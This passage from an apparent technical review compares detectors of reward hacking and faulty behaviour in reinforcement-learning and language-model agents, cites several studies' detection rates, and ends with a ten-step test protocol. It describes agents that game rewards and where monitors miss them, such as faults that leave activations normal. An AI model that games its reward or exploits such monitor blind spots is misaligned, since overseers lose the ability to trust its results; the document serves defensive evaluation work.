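| Highway merge, wrong quantity | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic response, wrong quantity | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

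No detector was best in every test, which may be because their formulas respond to different kinds of deviation. A policy that differs from the trusted one by 0.9 at a tenth of the steps and agrees elsewhere has a mean distance of only 0.09 but a range of 0.9, while a policy that differs by 0.5 at every step has a mean of 0.5 and a range of zero. The scores are also coarse. Those for the pandemic task are consistent with comparing six policies with seven, which makes 42 pairs, so each pair changes the score by 2.4 percentage points.

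*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) judged whole policies on a larger scale, auditing fine-tuned language models for forbidden use of private documents. It tested 50 compliant and 50 violating policies for each data set. The audit reached an AUROC of 0.756 and caught 67% of the violating policies at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% hardly improved detection, so some violating policies gave a strong signal while others were indistinguishable from compliant ones.

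*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes of control tasks and games. One of its six detectors learns which sequences of three actions are common and flags episodes with unusual ones. Another is less practical because it needs the true objective, which a tester often lacks. Precision would also fall if reward hacking were rarer. For example, if a fifth of the labelled episodes contained it, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of only about 13% on a set where 1% of episodes did. Shihab et al. chose the thresholds in this preprint using the labelled episodes, so an independent test is needed.

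The highest recent scores come from language models that read the transcripts of other language models. Quan and colleagues tested six such detectors, without further training, on 5,021 cases. The best had an AUROC of 0.962 and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. However, the four strongest models tested on every source did worse on two sources of long runs with tools, which most resemble an agent's episodes. Their accuracy there was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower, and their detection rate was about 25 to 28 points lower.

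Pooling the sources can distort the AUROC, because a detector's score rises when it ranks an obvious hack from one source above an obviously clean case from another. When Quan and colleagues averaged the AUROCs of the separate sources instead, the leading model's score fell to 0.943 and another model overtook it. The same problem would arise in Mountain Car if a tester planted all the faults in episodes that start high on the slope and used normal episodes that start on the valley floor.

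None of these later studies used the tasks from 2022, so their scores do not show how much detection has improved on them.

### Harmless oddities and faults that look normal

Rare but harmless states, such as those from the corners of a wide grid of starting points, can cause many false alarms. A percentile threshold adds more. One of Shihab and colleagues' detectors flags scores above the 90th percentile of its training data, so it would flag about a tenth of similar episodes even if none contained a fault.

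It helps to cluster the flagged segments, inspect one or two from each group, and rank the groups by how much worse their episodes ended than others from similar starts. The test set should also include harmless unusual episodes. For example, a tester could add 50 episodes with unusual starts that the agent handles correctly and report their false-alarm rate separately. Without such episodes, a detector that only recognises unfamiliar states could pass the test.

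A detector can also miss misbehaviour that produces normal activations, and changing the threshold won't help if the recording lacks the evidence. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged 40 runs from the task description, the agent's transcript and the final outcome. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing. The true labels were also based on the grader's source code, the record of how the outcome was turned into a reward, and the task's configuration.

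For a control policy, the equivalent evidence would include the simulator's true state, each component of the reward and any errors in the physics. A record of the agent's true position is needed to distinguish an agent that exploits a faulty goal sensor from one that reaches the goal, because both networks receive the same reading and may produce the same activations.

Comparing similar runs can help when the evidence is present but subtle. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) shows a language model a group of coding runs and asks which are outliers and contain reward hacking. Quan and colleagues report that grouping runs this way improved detection on the paper's 517 runs. However, if most runs in a group share an exploit, a run without it may be the outlier.

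### A test protocol for one agent

The following test suits a small simulated task such as Mountain Car. The numbers are starting points, and a slower simulator may need smaller ones.

1. **State the reference.** Write down what the agent's behaviour will be compared with and what would count as a fault, before looking at any clusters.
2. **Record normal use.** Run 1,000 episodes from the usual starts. Save the states, actions, activations, rewards and true simulator state. Use 600 episodes for clustering, 200 for tuning and 200 for the final test.
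3. **Prepare the faults.** Reverse actions for 1, 5 and 20 steps, freeze or shift a sensor by several amounts, and train a policy with a known defect. Keep at least one kind of fault out of tuning. Add natural failures and harmless oddities if possible.
4. **Fix the settings.** Choose the layer, embedding, epsilon, MinLns and flagging rule on the tuning episodes, then leave them alone.
5. **Measure detection.** Add the test faults to the normal episodes one at a time, then in larger numbers. For each kind and size, report the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC. Calculate the precision for anomaly shares of 1% and 0.1%.
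6. **Report the uncertainty.** Finding 18 of 20 faults is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Even with no false alarms in 200 independent episodes, the true rate per episode could be as high as 1.5%.
7. **Repeat the clustering.** Use five embedding seeds, raise and lower epsilon by 10%, try a neighbouring layer, and omit the embedding. Report the ARI over time steps and the overlap between the flagged sets.
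8. **Run the baselines.** Score the same episodes by clustering raw states and actions, by return relative to similar starts, and at random.
9. **Look for common faults.** Run a trusted policy from the same starts, cluster both policies' episodes together and inspect every large cluster that only one of them supplies. If there is no trusted policy, say so in the results, because the test then cannot rule out a fault that the agent commits all the time.
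10. **Inspect the real flags.** Mix the 50 highest-ranked segments from ordinary episodes with 50 random unflagged ones, and have someone judge them without knowing which are which. For flags that still look like faults, rerun the episode with a different action and compare the returns.
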